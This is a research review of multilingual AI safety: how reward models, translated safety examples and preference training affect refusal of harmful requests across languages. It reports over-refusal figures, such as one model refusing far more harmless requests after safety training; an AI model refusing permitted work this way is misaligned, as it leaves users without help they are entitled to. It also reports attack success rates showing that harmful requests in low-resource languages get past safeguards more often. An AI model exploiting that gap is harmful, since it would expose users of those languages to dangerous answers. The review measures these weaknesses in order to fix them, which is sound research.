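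Shen and colleagues trained a reward model on translated pairs and tested how often it scored the better reply higher. It was right 63.3% of the time in high-resource languages and 49.4% in low-resource ones, where guessing would give 50%. Training a chatbot on such scores in a low-resource language such as Hausa therefore provides almost no useful information about which replies are safe. This could explain why reinforcement learning helped so little in their experiment.

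In *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails*, Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues (2026) build on this result to argue that developers must teach safety during pretraining. They claim that safety training after pretraining can't work well in low-resource languages because reward models perform at chance there. They acknowledge that the finding of chance-level accuracy comes mainly from Shen and colleagues and that other researchers should replicate it.

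They also cite *M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024), but it doesn't test the claim because none of its 23 languages belongs to Shen's low-resource group. Average accuracy ranged from 62.8% in Arabic to 68.7% in Portuguese, well above chance. The best model, GPT-4 Turbo, scored between 81.9% and 85.2% in every language. Reward models were usually less accurate outside English, but the study doesn't show how accurate they are in a language like Igbo.

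Ghosal and colleagues provide a clearer case of weak recognition than most of those in Aziz's study. They tested two newer open reward models in Bodo, Santali, Manipuri and Odia, using three collections of translated and manually checked replies. The 24 results ranged from 43.8% to 62.5%, and 18 were within five points of chance. In Santali, safe and unsafe replies also overlapped heavily in the model's activations. However, judging a reply is a different task from recognising a harmful request.

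A reward model's poor accuracy can sometimes be improved without changing the model. Ghosal and colleagues trained a program to choose pairs of good and bad replies in better-resourced Indian languages and show them to the reward model before each decision. On the safety collection, this raised the larger model's average accuracy in the four languages from 52% to 68%. The model must therefore already have contained some relevant information that it didn't use without these examples.

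Translation may account for part of the problem. Shen and colleagues translated both the training and test pairs with a small program, NLLB-1.3B. If its Kamba translations blurred the difference between safe and unsafe replies, no reward model could have learned that difference reliably. Gureja and colleagues found that reward models scored 1% to 3% higher on Google's translations than on those of a larger NLLB program. That effect is small, but they measured it in languages that both programs translate fairly well.

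Lucas and colleagues also tried to rule out the effects of translation by studying varieties of English. They tested 20 safety filters, which recognised harmful content with an average accuracy of 82.8% in standard American English and 67.1% across 50 dialects. Further training on dialect examples after pretraining reduced the overall gap to 0.2 points or less, although the filters still missed more harmful content in six dialects. The researchers emphasise the remaining differences, but the reduction is the larger result. Dialects are an easy case, however, because a model that knows standard English already understands most dialect writing.

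Even if reward models do perform at chance in Hausa, this would explain why safety training in Hausa fails but not why training in English fails to carry over, since a developer who trains only in English needs no scores for Hausa replies. Developers can also finetune a model on examples of good replies, which requires no reward model. In Shen's experiment, finetuning alone worked better than adding reinforcement learning for both groups of languages, but it still helped less in the low-resource ones.

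## Does safety training on translated examples close the gap?

Safety training on machine-translated examples usually narrows the gap, sometimes by more than half, but seldom closes it. In one of the best results, a Llama model trained on 100 examples per language failed to refuse 11% of harmful requests in Swahili, down from 38%, and 2% of those in English, down from 15%. It is less clear whether examples written by native speakers would work better, because hardly anyone has made a fair comparison.

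### What translation can do to a safety example

Few safety examples exist in most languages, and Lemofouet and colleagues list this shortage among the causes of weak safety in low-resource languages. Translating English examples is a cheap way to get more. *Aligning Large Language Models to Low-Resource Languages through LLM-Based Selective Translation* (2025) describes a project that used a language model to translate most of its Hindi training data. The project used Google's conventional translation software for the unsafe examples, about 5% of the total, because the language model might refuse to translate them.

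Translation can change how harmful a training example is. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) distinguishes "deleted toxicity", where a translation contains less abusive language than its source, from "added toxicity", where it contains more. Either could spoil the example. If a threat becomes harmless in Amharic but is still paired with a refusal, the model learns to refuse an innocent request. Translation is especially likely to lose hints and insinuations. *Toxicity-Aware Few-Shot Prompting for Low-Resource Singlish Translation* (2025), on the mixed English of Singapore, warns that context-dependent toxicity is hard to detect and may disappear in translation.

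Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) note in *MPO* that translations into low-resource languages often contain unusual phrasing, and a model trained on them may learn to phrase its refusals awkwardly too.

Even a perfect translation covers only the harms in the original examples. In *CultureGuard*, Joshi, Paul and colleagues (2025) would, for example, adapt a request for a joke about Jews into one about Sardars, or Sikhs, for India. They also check whether translation has changed an example's safety by translating it back into English and discarding it if a safety classifier labels the original and the back-translation differently.

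### Is training in English enough?

In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) tested how well safety training carries over between 12 European languages. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes a preferred reply to each request more likely relative to a rejected one, without a separate reward model.

The researchers in this study machine-translated their instructions and lists of crimes, and language models then wrote harmful requests directly in each language. The preferred reply was always a refusal. Because the examples are not translations, the experiment shows the effect of training in more languages rather than the effect of translation.

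They started from two Llama 3.1 models whose refusal behaviour other developers had removed, which made the effect of the new training easier to see. The table shows attack success rates for six larger languages (English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese) and six smaller ones (Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian):

| Training data | Examples | 70B model, larger languages | 70B model, smaller languages | 8B model, larger languages | 8B model, smaller languages |
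| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 67.17% | 68.69% | 59.77% | 58.99% |
| English only | 2,889 | 1.17% | 9.06% | 1.76% | 3.29% |
| Six larger languages | 17,334 | 0.59% | 5.18% | 2.56% | 3.85% |
| All 12 languages | 34,668 | 0.17% | 0.77% | 1.06% | 5.98% |

Safety training in English removed most of the unsafe behaviour in every language. The 70-billion-parameter model still gave harmful answers to 19.8% of requests in Slovenian and 13.5% in Slovak, compared with 0.05% in English. Training in all 12 languages reduced the Slovenian and Slovak figures to 1.5% and 0.7%. Some of that improvement may come from the larger amount of training, since the 12-language set has twelve times as many examples as the English one. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) also finds that training on high-resource languages does not reliably protect other languages unless the training data includes some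 examples in those languages.

The study calls the six smaller languages low-resource, but all of them have far more web text than Yoruba or Khmer. English training might carry over less well to those two languages.

The 8-billion-parameter model had a lower average attack success rate after training in English alone (2.52%) than after training in all 12 languages (3.52%). NASK, the Polish research institute where two of the researchers work, says in its summary that the 12-language data worked best for both models, but the published figures support this only for the larger model.

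### Safer in the wrong language

The smaller model had good results after English training, but it often failed to reply in the user's language. In the six smaller languages, the share of replies in the user's language fell from 84% before the training to 47% after it. In Slovak, the share after training was 23%.

The researchers also trained versions of this model on one language at a time. These are some of the results on Slovak requests:

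| Training language | Replies in Slovak | Attack success rate in Slovak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| French | 7.6% | 1.87% |
| English | 23.4% | 3.63% |
| Portuguese | 70.7% | 23.71% |
| Italian | 78.6% | 25.32% |

The versions that usually did not answer in Slovak were much safer than those that did. Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that making a small model answer in the user's language can reduce its safety. They infer this from differences between trained models, rather than from an experiment that forced one model to answer in Slovak. The larger model almost always answered in the user's language after every kind of training, so this trade-off did not arise.

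The single-language versions also suggest that safety carries over better between related languages. Training in Czech left an attack success rate of 3.9% in Polish but 18.8% in Latvian, and training in Spanish left 1.9% in Portuguese but 23.8% in Latvian. But training in Polish worked slightly better for Spanish (4.7%) than for Czech (5.6%), and training in English made the model safer in Polish than training in Polish did. Relatedness probably helps, but other differences between languages can outweigh it.

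### Using English as the target

The best evidence on machine-translated examples comes from Zhao and colleagues. Their method, multilingual reward-gap optimisation, uses a model's behaviour in English as a target for its behaviour in other languages. The reward gap measures how strongly a model favours a safe reply over an unsafe one:

reward gap = average log-probability per token of the safe reply − average log-probability per token of the unsafe reply

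This equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of the unsafe reply's perplexity to the safe reply's. Dividing by length matters because unsafe replies tend to be longer than refusals.

The gap was much larger in English than in low-resource languages. For Llama-3.1-8B, it averaged 1.58 in English, 0.60 in Arabic and 0.05 in Swahili. On the same 100 requests, the model failed to refuse 9% in English, 15% in Arabic and 57% in Swahili.

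An invented example shows how the training works. Suppose that, for one request in English, the safe reply has a perplexity of 2 and the unsafe reply has a perplexity of 8. The gap is ln(8/2), or about 1.39. In Swahili, the perplexities are 10 and 11, so the gap is only about 0.10. Training tries to reduce this penalty:

penalty = (β × gap in the other language − gap in English)²

β is a scaling factor, set to 1 for Llama. In this example, the penalty starts at about 1.7. It would fall to zero if the Swahili perplexities became 5 and 20, because their ratio would then match the English one. The English gap comes from the original model and stays fixed. A second penalty discourages changes to the model's internal activations for English requests, which protects its existing English abilities.

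The researchers took 100 English examples and used Google Translate to put them into six languages. They trained Llama on the same data with ordinary DPO for comparison. The table shows the share of harmful requests that each version failed to refuse on MultiJail, whose translations are human:

| Language | Before training | After DPO | After reward-gap training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 14.6% | 6.3% | 2.2% |
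| Korean | 52.4% | 15.9% | 4.8% |
| Arabic | 16.8% | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Bengali | 49.5% | 22.9% | 12.4% |
| Swahili | 37.8% | 37.1% | 10.8% |

Reward-gap training cut the difference in failure rate between English and Swahili from 23 percentage points to 9, and between English and Bengali from 35 to 10. DPO hardly helped in Swahili. These figures count irrelevant replies as failures, so some of the improvement may come from replacing irrelevant replies with refusals rather than from preventing dangerous answers.

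The method helped other models less. Averaged over six languages, the failure rate fell from 11.0% to 6.8% for Gemma-2-9B and from 37.6% to 30.3% for Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen still failed to refuse 92% of requests in Swahili. It barely knows the language and often produced text unrelated to the question, and a few hundred safety examples are too few to teach it Swahili.

Each request may not need its own English target. When the researchers gave every request the same target gap of 1.58, Llama's average failure rate was 5.1%, slightly below the 6.0% it reached with individual English targets, but it also scored slightly lower on a conversation test.

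### When are translated examples good enough?

The results of ordinary preference training depend heavily on the source of the examples. Llama's average failure rate fell from 31.9% to 14.7% after DPO on Google's translations, but a variant of DPO that used translations made by the language model itself raised it to 34.5%. Reward-gap training on the same kind of data lowered the rate to 5.6%, so even those translations contained useful information about safety.

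Translated safety examples can make a model much safer, just as translated web text can improve a model in other ways, so machine translation does not in itself make training data harmful. The outcome seems to depend on whether the translation preserves the contrast between safe and unsafe content, and whether the training method can tolerate mistakes. But only a few hundred chosen examples were used, so their success does not show that millions of unselected translated pages are harmless in pretraining.

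Filtering can also make up for having fewer translations. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a Hindi project in which 40,000 filtered translations worked at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones.

A small exploratory project suggests that translating more of each example could help. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not “Just Translate the Prompt”*, Al Sahili describes five weeks of work for a course by BlueDot, an AI safety training organisation. She used about 1,000 English safety examples and a 1.5-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning before answering. On one test in five languages, the average share of safe replies was 37% before training and 66% after training in English. Training with translated requests and English reasoning raised it to 81%, and translating the reasoning too raised it to 83%. Most of the gain over English training came from translating the requests,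 and the last two percentage points could easily be due to chance or to the automated judge, which nobody checked against human ratings.

### Are native examples better?

A fair test would train one copy of a model on examples written by native speakers and another on translations that cover the same harms, but the two sets are hard to match. *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) defends using strict translations in research on the grounds that native examples would also differ in meaning, context and length.

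The closest comparisons involve safety filters, which do not have to write a reply. Joshi and colleagues trained filters on versions of an English safety collection and tested them in nine languages, including Hindi and Thai. The scores combine missed and mistaken labels, and 100 is perfect:

| Training data | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| English only | 64.2 |
| Machine translations added | 81.7 |
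| Examples adapted to local culture, then translated | 82.8 |
| The same, plus deliberate attacks and stricter filtering | 84.2 |

Translation brought most of the improvement, while cultural adaptation added about one point. That gain probably understates the value of native examples, because a language model adapted the examples in English and sometimes made only superficial changes. Several tests also consisted of translated text, which favours a filter trained on translations.

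In *LionGuard 2*, a project from Singapore, Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to translate local online comments into Malay and Tamil to train a filter. Adding the translations lowered the filter's scores, so the team removed them. After reading samples, they suspected that the translator had weakened the abuse or misunderstood its context.

The same team found that a filter trained on real Singaporean comments scored 80.3, compared with 45.3 for one trained on public English collections. Combining the two gave 81.5. These results strongly support using local text, but they aren't evidence against translation, because the English collections were not translations.

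These results suggest that translation works better for harms that are similar everywhere, such as instructions for robbing a house, than for slang and local insults. Generic and local examples can also complement each other. Neuwinger and colleagues tested harmful requests in two versions that were identical except that one used generic terms and the other used local names. The two versions succeeded against the models about equally often, but of the requests that succeeded in at least one version, fewer than half succeeded in both. A developer who uses only generic translations would therefore miss some of these weaknesses.

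### What else changes?

Safety training can make a model refuse too much or damage its other skills. Neuwinger and colleagues measured both after training four open models on their template-based examples in 44 languages. They first finetuned each model on refusals, helpful answers to harmless requests, and general instructions. They then used DPO on replies that the model had written itself. The table gives results before and after both stages:

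| Model | Unsafe answers to harmful requests | Refusals of harmless requests | Maths score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apertus-8B | 10.3% → 1.4% | 10.3% → 6.3% | 63.3% → 51.4% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 2.3% → 1.3% | 23.2% → 6.0% | 80.2% → 72.4% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 21.5% → 2.9% | 2.7% → 19.8% | 83.0% → 76.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9% → 2.0% | 4.5% → 5.3% | 84.0% → 68.5% |

All four models became safer, but Olmo also refused many more harmless requests. Finetuning alone raised Llama's refusal rate on harmless requests to 14.1%, and DPO then removed most of the increase. Every model became worse at maths. The researchers suggest that this may be partly due to the general instructions in the training mixture, so the safety examples are not necessarily the cause.

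The safety gains were nearly as large in languages absent from the training data. However, the researchers used the same template method to make the training and test requests, which probably made the test requests easier for the trained models to recognise. On a separate test, the trained Olmo and the newer Apertus model gave fewer toxic replies, but Llama's rate of toxic replies rose from 4.4% to 6.1% and the older Apertus model's from 4.7% to 5.8%. The main comparison lacks a model trained on the English examples alone, so it does not show how much the translations contributed.

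Training can do damage that exam scores don't show. In the study of 12 European languages, training hardly changed scores on a general knowledge test, but some ratings fell on short everyday tasks, such as writing a polite request. A judge model's average rating of the 70-billion-parameter model in the six smaller languages dropped from 4.15 out of 5 to 3.31 after training in all 12 languages. Zhao and colleagues found little change in knowledge, maths or conversation after reward-gap training, but they did not report how often the models refused harmless requests.

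Training on multilingual safety data can make a model less safe. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, finetuned three small models on replies by OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 requests in ten languages. The rate of unsafe answers rose from 5.0% to 21.6% for Gemma-2-2B and from 5.7% to 8.3% for Qwen3-8B, but did not change reliably for Llama-3-8B.

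Bad translation is an unlikely cause. The requests came from XSafety's proofread translations, and *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* reports that over 99% of a sample passed inspection. Gemma also became much less safe in Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese, which all have plenty of text. The researchers mainly blame catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a narrow new task erases earlier learning. They also blame the roughly one third of replies that another model classed as borderline, for example because they discussed a dangerous subject at length while trying to stay harmless. Removing these replies reduced the damage, and two of the models ended up safer than before the training.

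## Does a language's share of translated text explain its weaker safety?

Nobody knows, because no published study appears to have compared languages' shares of translated text with their refusal rates, or varied the share in pretraining and then tested safety. Translated text could plausibly make a model either more or less safe in a language. The amount of text in a language is a better-studied predictor, but it leaves many differences in safety unexplained.

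### Why a correlation would not be enough

If models refused fewer harmful requests in languages with a larger share of translated text, the translated text would not necessarily be the cause. These languages also tend to have less text in total and fewer safety examples. Testers' translations into these languages are usually worse too, although this probably explains only a small part of the gap in refusals.

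Languages also differ in tokenisation. Before a model reads a text, a program called a tokeniser splits it into pieces from a fixed list. The list mostly reflects the languages with the most text, so a common English word is usually one piece, while a Khmer word may become many. The model must then infer the meaning from fragments and may fail to detect that a request is dangerous.

An invented example shows how misleading a correlation could be. In these five languages, refusal depends only on the amount of text and falls by 15 points with each tenfold drop in pages:

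| Language | Pages | Translation share | Harmful refusal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 100,000,000 | 5% | 90% |
| B | 10,000,000 | 15% | 75% |
| C | 1,000,000 | 30% | 60% |
| D | 100,000 | 40% | 45% |
| E | 10,000 | 50% | 30% |

Translation share and refusal rate have a correlation of −0.997, even though translated pages have the same effect on refusal here as any other pages. A developer who deleted the translations because of this correlation would make the model less safe. Language E would have only 5,000 pages left, and its refusal rate would fall from 30% to about 25%.

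Researchers could adjust for the amount of text, but only if it varies somewhat independently of translation share. If r is the correlation between translation share and the logarithm of the number of pages, the adjustment multiplies the uncertainty about the effect of translation by:

1 / √(1 − r²)

In the invented example, this figure is about 13, so we would learn almost nothing from five languages. With a correlation of 0.8, it would be only 1.7, and a study of many languages could work. The real correlation is unknown because nobody has measured the share of translated text for most languages. It may be fairly low, since many of the smallest languages have hardly any machine-translated text.

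The other differences need similar adjustments. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* suggests that a language's coverage in pretraining could affect whether a model recognises harm in that language, and its coverage in safety training could affect whether the model then refuses. Testing these explanations would take controlled comparisons and information about the training data in each language, but few developers publish that information.

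### How translated text could make a model less safe

The argument that translated text weakens safety has three steps. Machine-translated pages contain wrong words and unnatural sentences, so a model trained on them learns the language less well. The model then connects a dangerous request in that language less strongly with what it learned about harm in English. As a result, the request gets a low harmfulness score, like those Aziz and colleagues found in low-resource languages, and the model answers it.

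Some evidence supports the later steps. Ivanova measured how well Qwen2.5-14B's activations separated harmful requests from harmless ones, using the silhouette score, where a higher score means clearer separation. The score was 0.356 in English, 0.169 in Belarusian, 0.085 in Yoruba, 0.065 in Tajik and 0.046 in Bashkir. Compliance with harmful requests was higher in languages with lower scores, except that it was slightly higher in Tajik than in Bashkir.

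Ivanova also strengthened the model's tendency to refuse by adding to its activations a direction calculated from English requests. Compliance fell from 24% to 1% in Belarusian, but only from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. She links the weaker effect to how little Bashkir and Tajik text the model saw in training. She did not measure how much of that text was translated, and a shortage of text alone would explain her results just as well.

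The first step is the weakest, because translated text usually improves a model when native text is scarce. The type of error probably matters too. A model that learned unnatural word order from translations could still recognise a request for a bomb, but one that learned the wrong word for "bomb" might not.

### How translated text could make a model safer

Text translated from English keeps much of the original's content and phrasing. A model that learns Khmer from such text might process a Khmer sentence more like its English equivalent, so its English safety training would carry over better to Khmer.

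*Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* reports a correlation of 0.73 between how well a model matches sentences with their English versions and how well toxicity training carries over to other languages. This partly supports a link between translated text and safety, but the paper does not show that translated text improves sentence matching.

Leino and Tiedemann (2026), in *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations*, tested whether training on translated sentence pairs helps models learn representations shared across languages. They trained four models of 1.4 billion parameters, each on 200 billion tokens, about 80% English and 20% Finnish. English sentences paired with their Finnish translations made up 0%, 1%, 2% or 5% of the training text.

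The pairs made little difference. All four models peaked at about 0.7 on a score of how closely a model's activations for English sentences correspond to those for their Finnish translations. The pairs may have helped the models connect the languages earlier in training. They also slightly reduced the number of neurons (a model's internal units) that responded mainly to one language. For Finnish, the model without pairs had 4,666 of these neurons, and the others had between 4,485 and 4,538.

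The models were trained on at least 35 billion tokens of ordinary Finnish text, which may have been enough for them to connect the two languages without translation pairs. The pairs could matter more for a language with a thousandth as much text.

*OpenSeal* (2026) compares two models, one trained on English sentences paired with their translations into Southeast Asian languages and the other on the same English sentences paired with unrelated text in those languages. Training on real translations raised translation scores from 22.0 to 31.1 out of English and from 23.2 to 38.0 into English. It also improved paraphrase recognition by about two points, but made no significant difference on two tests of inference and everyday reasoning.

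These experiments also put each sentence next to its translation, which rarely happens in a web crawl. An English article and its Khmer version are normally on separate pages, and *How to Use Parallel Data for Multilingual Pretraining* (2026) explains that standard pretraining treats such documents as unrelated examples. Translations scattered across a crawl are therefore likely to connect languages less effectively than sentences paired on purpose. None of these three studies tested safety.

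### What each argument predicts

Languages with equal amounts of text but different translation shares would help to distinguish the arguments. Suppose languages P and Q each have 100,000 pages, but translations make up 10% of P's pages and 50% of Q's. The arguments make these predictions, if everything else is equal:

| | If translated text weakens safety | If translated text strengthens safety | If only the amount of text matters |
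| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P and Q | Model is safer in P | Model is safer in Q | Model is equally safe in both |
| A language with almost no translated text | Safer than its amount of text suggests | Less safe than its amount of text suggests | About as safe as its amount of text suggests |

Even a clear result for P and Q could be misleading, because P has 90,000 native pages and Q has only 50,000. A model could be less safe in Q because it was trained on less native text, even if the translations did no harm. Comparing Q with a language R that has 50,000 native pages and no translations would help to settle this. If the model were less safe in Q than in R, the translations would be harmful, and a developer should delete them. If it were safer in Q, the translations would be useful, even if native pages would be better.

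Real languages with almost no machine-translated text are not a clean test. Most of the web text in Tumbuka, for example, is religious writing translated by people. If translations connect a language with English, Bible translations might too, since the same verses exist in English. But scripture covers few of the topics in a safety test, so a model could do badly in Tumbuka for that reason alone.

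### Comparing published figures

Published figures for translation and refusal overlap in several languages. Thompson and colleagues chart the share of distinct sentences that have a translation somewhere on the web for 54 languages, and state the figures for English and French as examples. Aziz and colleagues give refusal rates for three small open models in 23 languages, including those two. The table sets the English and French figures side by side and adds two languages for which other researchers measured something related to translation share:

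| Language | Evidence of translation | Harmful refusal, average of three models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English | 9.4% of distinct sentences have a translation | 93.4% |
| French | 17.5% of distinct sentences have a translation | 90.4% |
| Yoruba | Readers found unnatural text in 0–5% of documents | 43.6% |
| Yiddish | At least 29.8% of pages are machine translated | Not tested |

French has a higher translated fraction and a lower refusal rate than English, which is consistent with the harmful-translation argument. But this is weak evidence, because any two points fit a straight line and English and French differ in many other ways. The line would also require an impossible translated fraction of over 140% to match 43.9%, the average refusal rate in Aziz's low-resource languages.

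The chart would allow a comparison of more languages, but the translated fractions are a poor measure of translation share because they include originals and human translations.

The models refuse far fewer harmful requests in Yoruba, although readers found little unnatural text in it. This seems to contradict the argument, but Yoruba could still have a large amount of machine-translated text that reads naturally. The table covers too few languages and uses three different measures, so it cannot test either argument.

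A better comparison may already be possible with Apertus, whose training data is public. *Apertus* lists the number of documents in each of the most common languages of the web collection the models draw on, and Neuwinger and colleagues have tested the models' safety in dozens of languages. Someone would still need to count the translated pages in each language and allow for the developers' quality filtering, which covered only the high-resource languages.

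The average safety gap is fairly small. On one set of harmful requests, Apertus-8B gave unsafe answers 8.5% of the time in the original English and 10.1% of the time in translation. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the figures were 8.5% and 13.0%. The gap could be much larger in individual languages.

### Does the amount of text predict safety?

Kanepajs, Ivanov and Moulange (2024), in *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI*, tested this directly in the 24 official languages of the European Union. They gave five leading models of the time 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests in each language, using Google Translate. They then estimated how the chance of complying with a harmful request changed with a language's share of Common Crawl:

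P(complies) = σ(b₀ + b₁ × log(share))

A negative b₁ means that a model complies more often in languages with less text. It was −0.15 for GPT-4o and −0.19 for Mistral Large 2, both statistically significant. If the logarithm is natural, a hundredfold drop in share would double the odds that GPT-4o complies and multiply Mistral's by 2.4. The results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B could have been due to chance. None of the models refused harmless requests significantly more often in languages with less text.

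Translation errors could account for some of the effect. Kanepajs and colleagues checked 19 harmful requests that a model had accepted in Latvian and found that translation had made two of them harmless. They warn that such errors could invalidate borderline results. All five models are also now out of date.

The pattern is clearer in a newer study by Nawal and colleagues, which includes smaller languages. In their page-fetching test, the average rate for harmful requests rose from 46.9% in English to 55.9% in Chinese and Hindi, and to 73.2% in Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole, which have much less web text. But the researchers did not know how much text in each language the models were trained on, so they could not separate the effect of the amount of text from that of its quality.

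### Do script, tokenisation and language family matter?

Shah and colleagues tested models in 38 languages and tried to explain why the models agreed with users' false or dangerous claims more often in some languages than in others. For Llama 3.1 8B, the three resource groups accounted for 32% of the variation between languages. Adding language family and script raised this to 61%. For the other five models, adding them raised the share by 17.5 to 31.2 percentage points.

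These increases are less impressive than they look, because adding categories to such a calculation, even meaningless ones, never lowers the result. With 38 languages, adding 15 random yes-or-no labels would raise Llama's figure by about 29 points on average, as much as family and script did. Representing the families and scripts of 38 languages could easily require 15 such labels.

A language's script is also hard to separate from how much the models were trained on that language. Shah and colleagues found that the Khmer, Lao and Burmese scripts predicted more agreement, but all three languages are in the study's "almost absent" group. Their scripts may only identify languages on which the models had little training.

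Their evidence on tokenisation has the same problem. For Mistral and Qwen, agreement was more common in languages whose words the tokeniser split into more pieces. Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M, whose tokenisers handle Indian scripts efficiently, did well in Indian languages. Shah and colleagues call this causal evidence, but the developers of these two models also trained them more in those languages. The researchers also counted words by the spaces between them, but Khmer, Lao and Burmese are not normally written with spaces between words. The number of pieces per "word" is therefore much too high in the languages where the models did worst.

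*IndicSafe* (2026), a safety test in 12 South Asian languages, reaches the opposite conclusion. It rules out poor script coverage as the cause of uneven safety because two tokenisers could represent all the text in its test requests, using only about 1.3 and 1.5 pieces per word. But these tokenisers belong to IndicBERT and XLM-R, not to the chatbots tested, whose own tokenisers could still be a problem. Refusal rates were also high in some languages with relatively little text. For example, one version of Mistral 7B refused 61.6% of requests in Punjabi.

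Other results suggest that script matters less than the amount of text. In the experiment by Nawal and colleagues, the models fetched pages for 77% of harmful requests in Haitian Creole, which uses the Latin alphabet, and 75% in Lao, which has its own script, but 58% in Hindi, which also uses a non-Latin script. Aziz and colleagues found that Llama refused 75.2% of harmful requests in Greek, but 38.6% in Swahili and 20.8% in Yoruba, both of which use the Latin alphabet.

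Language family predicts safety no more reliably. Llama refused 40.9% of harmful requests in Sinhala, which belongs to the same broad family as English, and 71.3% in Thai, which does not. Aziz and colleagues also tested whether examples in one low-resource language improved the detection of harmful requests in another. They found no stable pattern by family or script, and considered six languages too few for a firm conclusion.

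How closely languages are related may matter more for what a model learns from new safety training. *Breaking mBad! Supervised Fine-tuning for Cross-Lingual Detoxification* (2025) reports that training models to avoid toxic text worked better in Indo-European languages than in others for all four model versions tested. The researchers attribute this to similar scripts and larger amounts of pretraining text, two advantages that often occur together.

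No feature of a language, including its share of translated text, can explain why some models are safer than others in that language. Neuwinger and colleagues gave several models the same harmful requests in English and dozens of other languages. Olmo-3.1-32B gave unsafe answers to none of the English requests but to 13.7% of the translated ones. For Qwen3.5-27B, the figures were 0.5% and 0.4%. Qwen's developers may have used better text in the smaller languages, more safety training, or both. Qwen's results show that a model can refuse reliably in many languages despite the translated text on the web.
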